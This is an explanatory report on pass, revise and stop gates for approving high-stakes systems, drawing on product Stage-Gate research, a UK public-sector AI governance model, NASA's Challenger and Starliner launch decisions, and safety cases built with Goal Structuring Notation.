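# Pass, revise and stop gates for deciding whether a high-stakes system is ready for deployment

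## What a staged readiness gate is

A staged readiness gate is a review point that a system may not pass until someone with the authority to refuse has recorded a decision. Engineers and regulators use such gates where a mistake discovered after release would kill people or cost a great deal of money: before a rocket launch, before a medicine goes on sale, before a driverless car uses public roads and, more recently, before an AI company releases a new model. Developers divide the work into stages, with a gate between each stage and the next. The decision at each gate is one of three verdicts. PASS means the system may enter the next stage. REVISE means its makers must change something and return to the same gate. STOP means the system may not proceed and nobody expects it back in its present form.

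Organisations use different words for these verdicts. Product managers say "go" and "kill", while British officials say "remediate" and "pause". The underlying design is similar enough to describe with one set of terms.

### The six parts of a gate

Suppose a hospital wants software to sort patients' messages by urgency. The developers have tested it on old messages and now want a trial with two hundred patients. That trial is the *stage* the software would enter. The definition of the stage has to be narrow, because software fit for a supervised trial may be unfit for the whole hospital. The *evidence* is what the developers put forward: test results, a log of failures, and a plan for switching the software off. The *criteria* are the conditions the evidence has to meet, and someone should write them down before the results come in. The *gatekeeper*, here perhaps the medical director, compares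 the evidence with the criteria and records a decision, called the *verdict*. The gatekeeper must be free to refuse the trial without the developers' consent.

The remaining part is the action required after each verdict, which organisations easily leave out. After a PASS, someone opens access to the patients' messages. After a REVISE, the developers make named changes and the trial waits. After a STOP, the hospital ends the project or starts again with a different design. If the trial begins on the planned Monday whatever the medical director decides, the review is not a gate.

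In dangerous industries, developers often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The gate is the decision the gatekeeper makes after reading the safety case.

### When the evidence settles nothing

A REVISE verdict means the system has to change, though people often confuse it with an inconclusive result, which calls for more testing. Suppose the hospital requires the software to judge urgency correctly in 95 percent of messages, and it gets 850 right in a test of 1,000. That is enough evidence that the software falls short, so the verdict is REVISE. Someone has to improve the software or add a safeguard, such as a nurse who rereads every message it marks as routine. The changed system then needs new tests because the old results apply only to the earlier version.

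Now suppose the developers test only 20 messages and the software gets 19 right. That is exactly 95 percent, but with so small a sample, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. The result is inconclusive because the developers haven't found a fault or shown that the software is good enough. The remedy is to test the unchanged system on more messages.

A gatekeeper who confuses the need for more testing with the need for changes does harm. Ordering more testing of a system that has clearly failed invites the developers to keep testing until it passes by luck. If nobody has tested the system enough, ordering changes makes the developers discard the evidence they have. Either way, the system may not go forward in the meantime.

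### Stage-Gate and its five outcomes

NASA was already dividing projects into phases with reviews between them in the 1960s, but the best-known version of the design is Stage-Gate, a method for commercial product development. Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, created it, and it spread from the 1980s onwards. Cooper and Zhao (2026) recall in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* that it was meant to help firms that had no clear criteria for continuing a project and too many projects competing for the same resources. Each stage prescribes work that produces information, and at each gate senior managers use that information to decide whether to commit more money. Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, list five possible outcomes of a gate, which only roughly match the verdicts of a safety gate.

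| Outcome in Stage-Gate | Meaning for a product | Nearest verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go | Managers approve the project, its plan and its resources, and set a date for the next gate | PASS |
| Conditional go | Managers approve the project provided that certain events occur or the team completes key actions | PASS with conditions |
| Recycle | The project looks promising, but the team's deliverables are missing or substandard; the team tries again | REVISE, or inconclusive if only test results are missing |
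| Hold | The project passes, but the timing is wrong or better projects need the same resources | None |
| Kill | The project is a poor investment; work and spending end | STOP |

"Hold" has no counterpart because it concerns the firm's priorities, not the product's merits. The "kill" row shows a larger difference. Stage-Gate protects a firm's money, so the firm kills a project when it is a bad investment. High-stakes systems can use the same gate process, but they need other criteria to stop a profitable product that injures people.

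### Gates with teeth

The University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 5*, a digest of research on product gates, includes a survey of 105 business units that found some firms' gates were largely progress reviews, so projects rarely ended there. As part of the remedy, Cooper (2008), in *Perspective*, proposed "gates with teeth", which can actually stop a weak project, together with clearly defined gatekeepers and rules for how they behave.

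The fullest figures come from Cooper and Edgett's article, which draws on a 2011 survey of 211 businesses. In about half of them, gate meetings produced no decision and served as information sessions. In about half, too, gatekeepers were often absent and meetings were often cancelled. Only 37.3 percent of respondents said gatekeepers usually made high-quality contributions. Among the best-performing businesses, 85 percent had written go/kill criteria, compared with a quarter of the worst.

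These numbers deserve some caution. Respondents rated their own firms, and the researchers recruited them through the membership and mailing lists of the two organisations that ran the study. Cooper and Edgett also run a company that sells Stage-Gate, so they stand to gain from a finding that most gates are bad. The "best performers" come to about 27 firms and the "worst" to about 37. The contrast between them is weak evidence that good gates cause good results, both because the groups are small and because well-run firms probably run their meetings well too. The simpler finding, that many gate meetings decide nothing, has outside support. Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), writing for the consultancy McKinsey, described stage gates that people regard as "process formalities". They said this happens because funding rarely stops at a gate, so attendees have little incentive to prepare for a decision.

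Cooper and Zhao now concede much of this. They write that teams came to treat getting through the gate as winning and put their effort into slide decks and rehearsals. The decisions were also poor, since only about 30 percent of the projects that firms approve for development succeed in the market. They propose asking gatekeepers whether there is a good reason *not* to move ahead and, if there is none, giving a conditional go and learning from customers. They recognize that a project could then continue indefinitely, so they suggest live dashboards that would trigger a new review when the signs turn bad, though they found none on sale for product development.

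This may well be sensible for a commercial product, since the firm loses some money on a flop and learns something from it. But the new question shifts the burden of proof from the team, which had to show that its project deserved to proceed, to the gatekeeper, who now has to show that it does not. Applied to the hospital's software, that rule would let through any defect that nobody had yet found and expose patients to it.

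### Hard blocks: why a good average is not enough

Gatekeepers often use a scorecard. *Winning at new products* (Cooper, 2006) recommends one with six to ten factors, such as product advantage and technical feasibility, which senior managers rate at the meeting. Scorecards make discussion somewhat more disciplined, but they also let strength in one area offset weakness in another, even when no strength elsewhere should make up for that weakness.

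Suppose the hospital scores its software out of 10 on five equally weighted criteria and sets the pass mark at an average of 7. The software gets 9 each for sorting routine messages, speed, ease of use and protecting patients' data, but 2 for recognising emergencies. The average is 38 ÷ 5 = 7.6, so it passes. If it had missed every emergency and scored 0 on that criterion, the average would have been 7.2 and it would still have passed.

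Giving emergencies more weight has a limited effect. They would need more than two sevenths of the total weight, about 29 percent, before a score of 2 pulled this average below 7, and if the developers then raised the other scores to 10, the software would pass again. A hard block is a condition that prevents PASS however good the other scores are. With a hard block, the hospital's rule would require both an average of at least 7 and a score of at least 8 for recognising emergencies.

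Each hard block adds another way for a sound system to fail, especially when the tests are noisy, and a gate with thirty of them may never let any system pass. Hard blocks should be reserved for defects that the gatekeeper would not accept in exchange for any benefit.

### Conditional passes and waivers

A gatekeeper who has reservations can still let a system proceed by granting a conditional pass or a waiver. With a conditional pass, the system enters the next stage under stated conditions. With a waiver, the gatekeeper records that the system fails a criterion but lets it proceed anyway, accepting the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

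Conditions vary in strength. The medical director might allow the trial only while a nurse rereads every message marked as routine. That condition takes effect on the first day, and anyone can check whether the nurse is there. If she instead allows the trial because the developers promise to fix the emergency problem within a month, she gives up her only leverage, which is her approval. Such a promise needs a deadline, a named person to check it, and a consequence that takes effect without another meeting, such as the trial ending on the thirtieth day if the problem remains.

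Waivers are sometimes legitimate, because people who write criteria in advance cannot foresee every case. An open exception with a stated reason and a signature is far better than reinterpreting the test results generously. But after one waiver turns out well, the next is easier to sign, even though one good outcome is very weak evidence about a rare failure. A hard block is also ineffective if the manager whose deadline is at stake can waive it.

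### Universal Credit and the "reset" rating

Officials can also leave the criteria unchanged but not rate a project on the scale. Universal Credit was a large reform of the British welfare system that depended on a troubled new IT system. The Major Projects Authority, which reviewed big public projects for the government, rated each one on a five-step scale from green to red, based on how confident it was of delivery. In February 2013 its reviewers expressed serious concerns about Universal Credit, and according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013), the government "reset" the programme because of them. Up to this point the review had worked, because the reviewers had found a problem and the government had changed the plan.

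The Authority published its ratings of 199 projects in May 2014 but gave Universal Credit none of the five colours. The New Statesman (2014) reported that the Authority had replaced the programme's amber/red status with "reset", a classification no major project had received before. The earlier rating is uncertain, because *Projects report finds fewer outliers* (Agbonlahor, 2014) gives it as red. In a footnote on page 12, quoted by Tech Monitor, the Authority explained that it had worked on a plan to put the roll-out on "a more secure footing" and that the label reflected the project's new status.

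Accounts differ on where the label came from. The Independent's *Letter from the Whitehall Editor*, a comment piece, attributed it to a protest by Iain Duncan Smith, the minister responsible. IBTimes UK reported a claim by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that his department had created the category to avoid scrutiny. The committee itself raised this motive as a concern rather than a finding. In City AM's *DWP accused of attempting to hide failings on universal credit reform*, its chair, Margaret Hodge, says only that the rating "may have been" an attempt to keep information secret. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2014), the government said that "reset" referred to the change of delivery plan and management in early 2013.

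Even if that reply is entirely honest, the "reset" label did not rate the chances of delivery, which was the scale's purpose. It showed only that there was a new plan, and a reader in May 2014 could not tell whether that plan was green or red. Public Sector Executive's *Universal credit and HS2 delivery 'in doubt'* (2015) reported that the programme was rated amber/red when it returned to the scale the following year, so the missing rating was probably unfavourable too. In the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report into the Major Projects Authority* (2014), Hodge supported the reviewers' work but doubted that they could improve project delivery across government without stronger powers.

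### A current design: the UK model for public-sector AI

The Central Digital and Data Office's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (May 2026) combines most of these elements. It is a reference model for British public bodies that want to use AI in their services, and it has a gate at each of four phases.

| Phase | Question at the gate | Possible decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | Is the use of AI valid, and can the team identify the risk? | Proceed, pivot, stop |
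| Managed beta | Can the service work safely with limited users under controlled conditions? | Proceed, remediate, pause |
| Beta | Can it work safely with real users under controlled conditions? | Proceed, remediate, pause |
| Live | Can it run safely and reliably at scale, even when the AI degrades, fails or changes? | Go live, limited live, delay, reassess |

The evidence a team must bring depends on which of four risk tiers its system falls into. R1 covers uses such as internal lookups, R2 drafting assistants for staff, R3 the triage of benefit claims, and R4 decisions with legal or safety consequences. Each tier sets thresholds for four measures. Task accuracy must reach 70 percent at R1, 85 at R2, 92 at R3 and 95 at R4. The largest permitted gap in accuracy between protected groups shrinks from 15 percentage points at R1 to 10, 5 and 3 at the higher tiers. The other two measures are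 unsupported claims and the refusal of unsafe requests. A service that misses any one threshold must pause, however well it does on the others. For example, a service with 99 percent accuracy and a six-point gap between groups would meet both of those thresholds at R2 but miss the gap threshold at R3. Departments may set stricter thresholds, but only a central AI Governance Board can approve looser ones, so project teams cannot waive their own requirements.

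A PASS under this model can also lapse. If a supplier replaces the underlying AI model, the owner of an R1 service only receives a notice, but an R4 service must stop until the team has revalidated it and the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project, has signed it off.

Offering "stop" only at the pilot looks like a weakness, because most evidence about real users comes later. A gatekeeper who concludes during beta that a service should never run can only "pause" it, which leaves the team in place and waiting to resume. It is also unclear who the gatekeeper is. The Central Digital and Data Office requires a departmental Assurance Board to sign off every R3 and R4 service, but its table of responsibilities lists the senior responsible owner as accountable for the decision to go live and the board as one of those consulted. A department could read that table as permission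 to launch over the board's objection.

### How to recognise a formality

A gate has become a formality when its verdict no longer depends on the evidence. Nobody can observe this directly, but a long run of PASS verdicts is one sign. It is a weaker sign than it looks, because teams that expect a strict review fix or withdraw their worst systems beforehand. An outsider should therefore also check whether anyone delayed or changed a system because a review was coming. If nobody did, and there were no refusals either, the gate is probably a formality.

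Dates are harder to explain away. A company may have announced the launch or spent the money before the gatekeepers met, or the criteria may be dated later than the test results. Old conditions are also revealing if their deadlines passed without anyone checking, or if the same waiver was renewed at every review. A verdict that wasn't on any earlier version of the scale is revealing too.

The content of the file also matters. The British model grades teams' answers from 1 to 4. An answer of only "We have tested this" gets a 1, while a 4 requires a result, a control that deals with it, a named owner for that control, and a commitment to revise. A PASS that rests on grade 1 answers is not based on the evidence. The model also has assessors ask each pilot team what would cause it to stop or redesign the project. Gatekeepers can answer the same question in writing before the results arrive, so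 that anyone with the answer and the results can later check whether the verdict followed from them.

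## NASA launch reviews: Challenger and Starliner

NASA holds a flight readiness review before it launches people into space. In January 1986 reviewers approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. In June 2024 the agency launched the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which temporarily lost control as it approached the International Space Station. At another readiness review that August, officials refused to let its two astronauts return in the capsule. Before all three decisions, engineers had seen warning signs but could not say how likely a disaster was, so the decisions depended heavily on how officials treated that uncertainty.

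### Four levels of certification

The shuttle's launch review went up through four levels of management. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the procedure and names the people who followed it. The last column of the table below covers the solid rocket boosters, the part that failed.

| Level | Who | Task | In January 1986 |
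| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IV | Contractors | Certify in writing that their own part of the shuttle is ready | Joseph Kilminster of Morton Thiokol |
| III | NASA project managers | Review the contractor's certificate and endorse it | Lawrence Mulloy, at the Marshall centre in Alabama |
| II | Shuttle programme manager | Receives the certification of every part | Arnold Aldrich, at the Johnson centre in Texas |
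| I | Associate Administrator for Space Flight | Chairs the final review, about two weeks before launch | Jesse Moore, at headquarters |

A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch. It met the day before launch to close any remaining work, and senior officials encouraged people to report new problems up until liftoff.

Two kinds of rule could also hold a shuttle on the ground. Launch commit criteria were limits written in advance, some absolute and some advisory. A launch constraint was a block that a manager placed on future flights after a problem turned up. Managers could waive a constraint for a given flight, and no rule required them to submit the waiver to higher levels of management. Engineers who disagreed with a decision relied on the same managers to pass on their objections.

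### A hard block and six waivers

Thiokol built each booster from segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. At ignition the joint flexed, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Gas sometimes got past the first ring ("blow-by") or burned part of it away ("erosion"). From December 1982 NASA listed the seal as "Criticality 1", meaning it had no back-up and its failure could destroy the shuttle.

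In July 1985, a post-flight inspection found erosion on a secondary O-ring, which meant the primary O-ring in that joint had failed. NASA then placed a launch constraint on later flights, which is a hard block in this report's terms. Mulloy, the manager responsible for the boosters, could both impose and waive this constraint. He waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Neither Kilminster's certificate nor the endorsement he signed with Mulloy mentioned the O-rings, and the Rogers Commission found nothing about them in several inches of readiness paperwork. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the commissioners did not accept this. When Aldrich went back through the records, he also found that the booster project had never filed the anomaly reports that would have reached him, because it had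 not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

On 23 January Moore announced that Challenger would be ready to fly once staff had closed the remaining open items. His decision could not take the O-ring evidence into account because nobody had put it in the file.

### The evening of 27 January

Crosswinds postponed the launch to the morning of 28 January, when the forecast was about 26°F (−3°C). At 2 p.m. the day before, the management team discussed what the cold might do to water drains and safety showers, but nobody mentioned the O-rings.

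The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah. The coldest previous launch, a year earlier, had taken place with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C) and produced the worst blow-by of any flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring moved too slowly, the second might no longer be able to seal either.

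In the first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as advice to delay and urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II was his.

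The second conference began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented his engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. Kilminster, asked for his own view, said he could not recommend a launch. If the call had ended there, NASA would probably have postponed the launch.

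Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said a management decision was necessary and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers.

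They argued that O-rings had still sealed in earlier tests after engineers cut pieces out of them, which suggested that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far. They also argued that if it failed anyway, the secondary ring would be in position to seal. But the engineers were worried about how fast a cold ring would move, and the cutting tests measured how much damage a ring could take. Mulloy testified that those tests had taken place at ambient temperature. NASA had two tests at 30°F in which a ring sealed, but they used a test fixture instead of a real joint.

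At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern, that the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said that nobody had polled him and that no engineer had argued for the launch.

### What the senior officials did not know

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept objecting after the call. The NASA managers told him the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to tell him that storms might keep ships from recovering the boosters and their parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the O-ring matter belonged to Level III, had been resolved there, and had violated no launch criterion.

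At 5 a.m., William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned that Thiokol had raised a concern about the temperature and then withdrawn it. Lucas was outside the launch approval chain and did not pass this on. A few hours later, inspectors checking the launch pad for ice measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster. They did not report the reading because no launch criterion covered surface temperature.

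Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Thomas said that if he had, he would not have launched below 53°F.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Boisjoly testified that contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening he and his colleagues had to show that it was unsafe. Lund, who had changed sides, described the same shift: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said he realized only several days later how completely the roles had switched.

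Thiokol had no flight experience below 53°F and no reliable way to predict how the joint would behave at 26°F. This ignorance was reason enough to wait if NASA had to prove the launch safe, but it left the engineers without a case if Thiokol had to prove the launch unsafe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, pointed out that a proof that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held on the day of the accident. NASA treated an inconclusive result as a PASS when it should have kept the shuttle on the ground.

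Mulloy had reasonable grounds to object. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a launch criterion for joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He feared that the new rule might prevent flights until April. Changing criteria at the last minute is usually a bad sign at a gate, and 53°F was only the lowest temperature anyone had tried. Another flight had shown blow-by at 75°F, so temperature was not the only cause.

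But last-minute changes are suspicious mainly when they make it easier to pass. Nobody had written a criterion for these conditions because nobody expected them, and the lack of one was no evidence that the joint would work in them. McDonald also argued that the motor wasn't approved for use below 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because the thin rubber rings would cool in a few hours, while such a large mass of propellant would hardly cool in that time even at 100 degrees below zero.

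### Normalization of deviance, or misconduct?

The Rogers Commission blamed managers. It concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It also concluded that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the commission's charge was that the managers knew or should have known about the danger but neither told senior officials nor acted promptly to reduce it.

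The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). When engineers first find damage that the design does not allow for, they study it, decide that there is enough margin and record it as acceptable. They then compare the next damage with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design, which allowed for none. After several rounds, a defect that would once have grounded the shuttle has become routine without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. Deadlines matter in Vaughan's account too, but as part of a culture that everyone took for granted.

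Much of the official record fits her explanation. The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Erosion had become so ordinary that it no longer counted as an anomaly. Even Boisjoly, the strongest opponent of the launch, had accepted some of it. One of the charts he showed that evening set out the reasons for continuing to fly, and he testified that he was comfortable with them as long as conditions stayed within past experience. His acceptance suggests that misconduct was not the whole explanation.

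Normalization explains the evening itself much less well. The forecast was 27 degrees below anything in the flight record, so nobody had got used to launching in such cold, and Thiokol's engineers said so. Lund reversed his advice after an important customer rejected it, without any new test of a cold joint. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had influenced him much, but pressure is still the more natural explanation for that half hour. The managers' silence towards Aldrich fits either account, since they may have sincerely believed the matter was closed or may have preferred not to reopen it.

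Normalization probably explains why the O-rings were missing from the readiness file, and pressure probably explains why Thiokol changed its answer. The two explanations imply different remedies. If the managers were dishonest, NASA could replace them, but honest successors would normalize the next defect just as easily. They would need someone outside the project to keep comparing the damage with the original design.

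### The changes after Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Insulating foam came loose during launch and struck its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers were used to it, much as Vaughan would have predicted.

NASA then created three technical authorities: the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. Each has staff within the project teams but is independent of the programme manager. Russ DeLoach, the safety chief in 2024, recalled in SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions* that programme managers at the time of both accidents could decide almost on their own. Officials now also present and reconcile any formal dissents at an agency-level readiness review, as NASA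 (2024) explained during the Starliner mission. In 1986, such a process could have carried McDonald's objections past Mulloy and Reinartz.

### What NASA knew when it launched Starliner

Boeing developed Starliner under NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which pays companies to carry astronauts in spacecraft that the companies design. SpaceX's Crew Dragon was already flying regularly, but NASA wanted a second spacecraft so that a problem with one would not leave the agency without transport.

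Thrusters that steer the capsule had failed on both of its uncrewed flights. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), tests before the first flight had suggested that the thrusters might run hotter than their approved limits. On that flight, in December 2019, a timing error made them fire excessively and ten failed, as NASASpaceflight (2026) reported. In August 2021, 13 of 24 propulsion valves stuck shut during a countdown test, and Boeing replaced the service module, which holds most of the thrusters. Three more thrusters failed on the second flight, in May 2022.

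A year later, Steve Stich, the programme manager, said in a NASA update that all anomalies from the second flight were closed. Investigators later disagreed about what "closed" had meant. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in February 2026 that the earlier inquiries had often stopped at the immediate cause, and that some had accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA accepted the risk of further thruster trouble on the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem.

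Two more problems emerged shortly before launch. Helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, was leaking. Engineers also discovered that the system did not meet NASA's requirement to tolerate two failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that this flaw dated from early in development. Starliner launched anyway on 5 June 2024, with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard.

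The next day five thrusters shut down as the capsule approached the station, and the crew could no longer fully control its movement. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. Seven of its eight helium manifolds leaked during the mission.

### Why the crew came home in another spacecraft

Engineers spent the summer firing the thrusters in orbit and testing similar ones on the ground. In August, Stich conceded that they could not prove the ground tests had reproduced what was happening in space, The Space Review reported. At one meeting, managers asked whether people had all the data they needed for a good decision. DeLoach told SpaceNews that most of those asked wanted more work first.

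On 24 August Ken Bowersox, the head of NASA's space operations, chaired the readiness review. He polled the senior managers of each organisation involved in human spaceflight and said that they all wanted the crew to return in a different vehicle (collectSPACE, 2024). NASA explained in its announcement, reproduced in TechPlugged's *NASA Decides to Bring Starliner Spacecraft Back to Earth Without Crew*, that the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its safety requirements. The officials refused to return the crew on Starliner because nobody could show that it was safe enough, even though they had not shown that it would fail. This reversed the rule that had applied to Challenger's O-rings.

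The technical authorities and the dissent process almost certainly helped NASA decide against returning the astronauts on Starliner, since it cited disagreement among experts as a reason. But refusing also had relatively minor drawbacks, because the astronauts could wait on the station for a Crew Dragon and the empty Starliner could still fly home and produce test data. The reforms don't deserve all the credit for the decision, especially since the same safeguards were in place in June and did not stop the launch.

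Starliner landed safely without its crew in September, but a thruster in the crew module failed during the descent. The thrusters that had worried NASA all summer were in a separate section. The failure left only one thruster to control rotation around one axis, and The Space Review quotes the investigators' conclusion that losing it too would have killed anyone aboard. The reviewers had not predicted this danger when they decided to keep the crew off the capsule. A system whose failures are poorly understood may have other faults besides the known one.

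### What the later investigation found

In February 2025 NASA commissioned an independent team to investigate the flight, and a year later it published a redacted version of the team's 312-page report. The organisational findings are based on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. Some interviewees felt that NASA was expected to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared opposing the programme's position to "pushing a rock uphill". The burden of proof had therefore been reversed again, as it was before the Challenger launch, even though technical authorities were in place and NASA staff knew the Challenger case well.

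In September 2024 Stich described the debate over the crew's return as tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting", The Space Review reported. But interviewees told the investigators that there had been yelling. A unanimous poll on 24 August is consistent with both accounts, because it recorded people's final positions but not how hard it had been to argue for them.

The investigators also criticised the approval to launch. They found the programme's case for flying inadequate because nobody fully understood the earlier thruster failures and the fixes were incomplete. NASA had supervised Boeing so lightly that it didn't know enough to certify the capsule with confidence. A gatekeeper in that position depends on the contractor's account of its own product, much as Moore had depended on a certificate that left out the O-rings. The investigators traced part of the problem to the goal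 of having two providers, which had made the programme more willing to accept risk.

Schedule pressure had built up for years. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so there was rarely time for a long investigation. NASASpaceflight quotes Isaacman as referring to "decision fatigue" after more than thirty scheduled attempts. Many witnesses believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. As with Challenger, the evidence supports both explanations, since engineers had grown used to thrusters failing and managers had reasons not to look too closely.

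During the Starliner mission, it was unclear which meeting was the gate for deciding the crew's return. The management team published no agendas, so people attended every session in case the decision was made there. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside, attributed some of the confusion to NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a close call after the docking. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to the agency's safety office. Without one, the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026.

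Isaacman then said that before the next crewed flight, NASA must understand and correct the technical causes, fully qualify the propulsion system and carry out the appropriate ones among the investigators' 61 recommendations. This hard block is sensible, but someone still has to decide when a cause is understood. Aerospace America reported that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when Isaacman announced these conditions.

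## Safety cases: how they work, and how the Nimrod case failed

The officials who approved Challenger's last launch never saw the O-ring evidence, because nobody had put it in the file. Engineers write safety cases partly to prevent such omissions, because readers can see when a connected argument is missing a piece. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, and some companies now also write them for driverless cars and AI models. But someone still has to check the argument for gaps. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed off work on a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft while the hazard that later killed 14 people was still marked "Open" in it.

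### From the top claim to the evidence

*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as that a reactor's fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of facts, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why those facts are enough to support the claim. People writing a safety case usually break a large claim into sub-claims. They also have to state the system, use and setting that the claim covers (the context) and what the argument takes for granted (the assumptions).

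For the hospital that wants to try out software for sorting patients' messages, the top claim could be "The trial is acceptably safe", but nobody can check a claim that vague. The developers therefore add context by stating that the trial covers 200 adults for three months and that a nurse rereads every message the software marks as routine. They also define "acceptably safe" to mean that staff should expect to overlook at most 0.2 emergencies during the trial, or one in every five such trials.

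The developers decide to argue hazard by hazard. The software might mark an emergency as routine, or it might crash and deliver no messages, so they need a sub-claim that each of these risks is small enough. They also need a sub-claim that they have found all the serious hazards, because otherwise the easiest way to write a convincing safety case would be to list very few.

The estimated risk from wrongly sorted emergencies is within the limit. The developers expect 20 emergencies during the trial. In testing, the software marked 20 of 400 old emergency messages as routine, or 5 percent, so it should get about one wrong in the trial. In another test, nurses spotted 90 percent of the emergencies hidden among routine messages, which suggests a 10 percent chance that the nurse overlooks that one too. The expected number of missed emergencies is therefore 0.1, which leaves another 0.1 for crashes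 and everything else.

This arithmetic holds only if nurses are as good at spotting the emergencies that the software misses as they are at spotting any others. But both could miss an emergency if the patient writes only that she has felt "a bit odd since Tuesday". The developers can check by giving nurses the 20 messages that the software got wrong. If the nurses catch only half of them, the expected number of overlooked emergencies rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the top claim is false. The original test results would all still be correct. The mistake would be in the step from the results to the claim, and a safety case is useful largely because its authors have to write that step down.

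Writing down an assumption doesn't always prevent it from being treated as a fact later in the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has found this to be a common fault. For example, an early chapter might assume that two safety systems are far enough apart that one fire couldn't destroy both, and later chapters then rely on this as if someone had shown it.

### Goal Structuring Notation

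Engineers used to write these arguments as ordinary prose. Researchers at the University of York found such prose unclear and badly structured, and developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to replace it, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an entry in the national assessment of university research. GSN is a way of drawing the argument as a tree. The top claim, which GSN users call a goal, is at the top, and the evidence is at the bottom. The hospital's tree would contain these elements:

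| Element | Shape | In the hospital's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Rectangle | The trial is acceptably safe |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | 200 adults, three months, a nurse rereads every "routine" message |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | Staff should expect to overlook at most 0.1 wrongly sorted emergencies |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Nurses spot the software's mistakes as easily as other emergencies |
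| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of the test on 400 old messages |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a small diamond beneath it | Patients are safe if the software crashes |

Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context and assumptions. The diamond is especially useful to a gatekeeper because it shows her that the developers have not yet argued that patients are safe during a crash, which she could easily miss in a few hundred pages of prose. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes claim trees, a simpler version of these diagrams.

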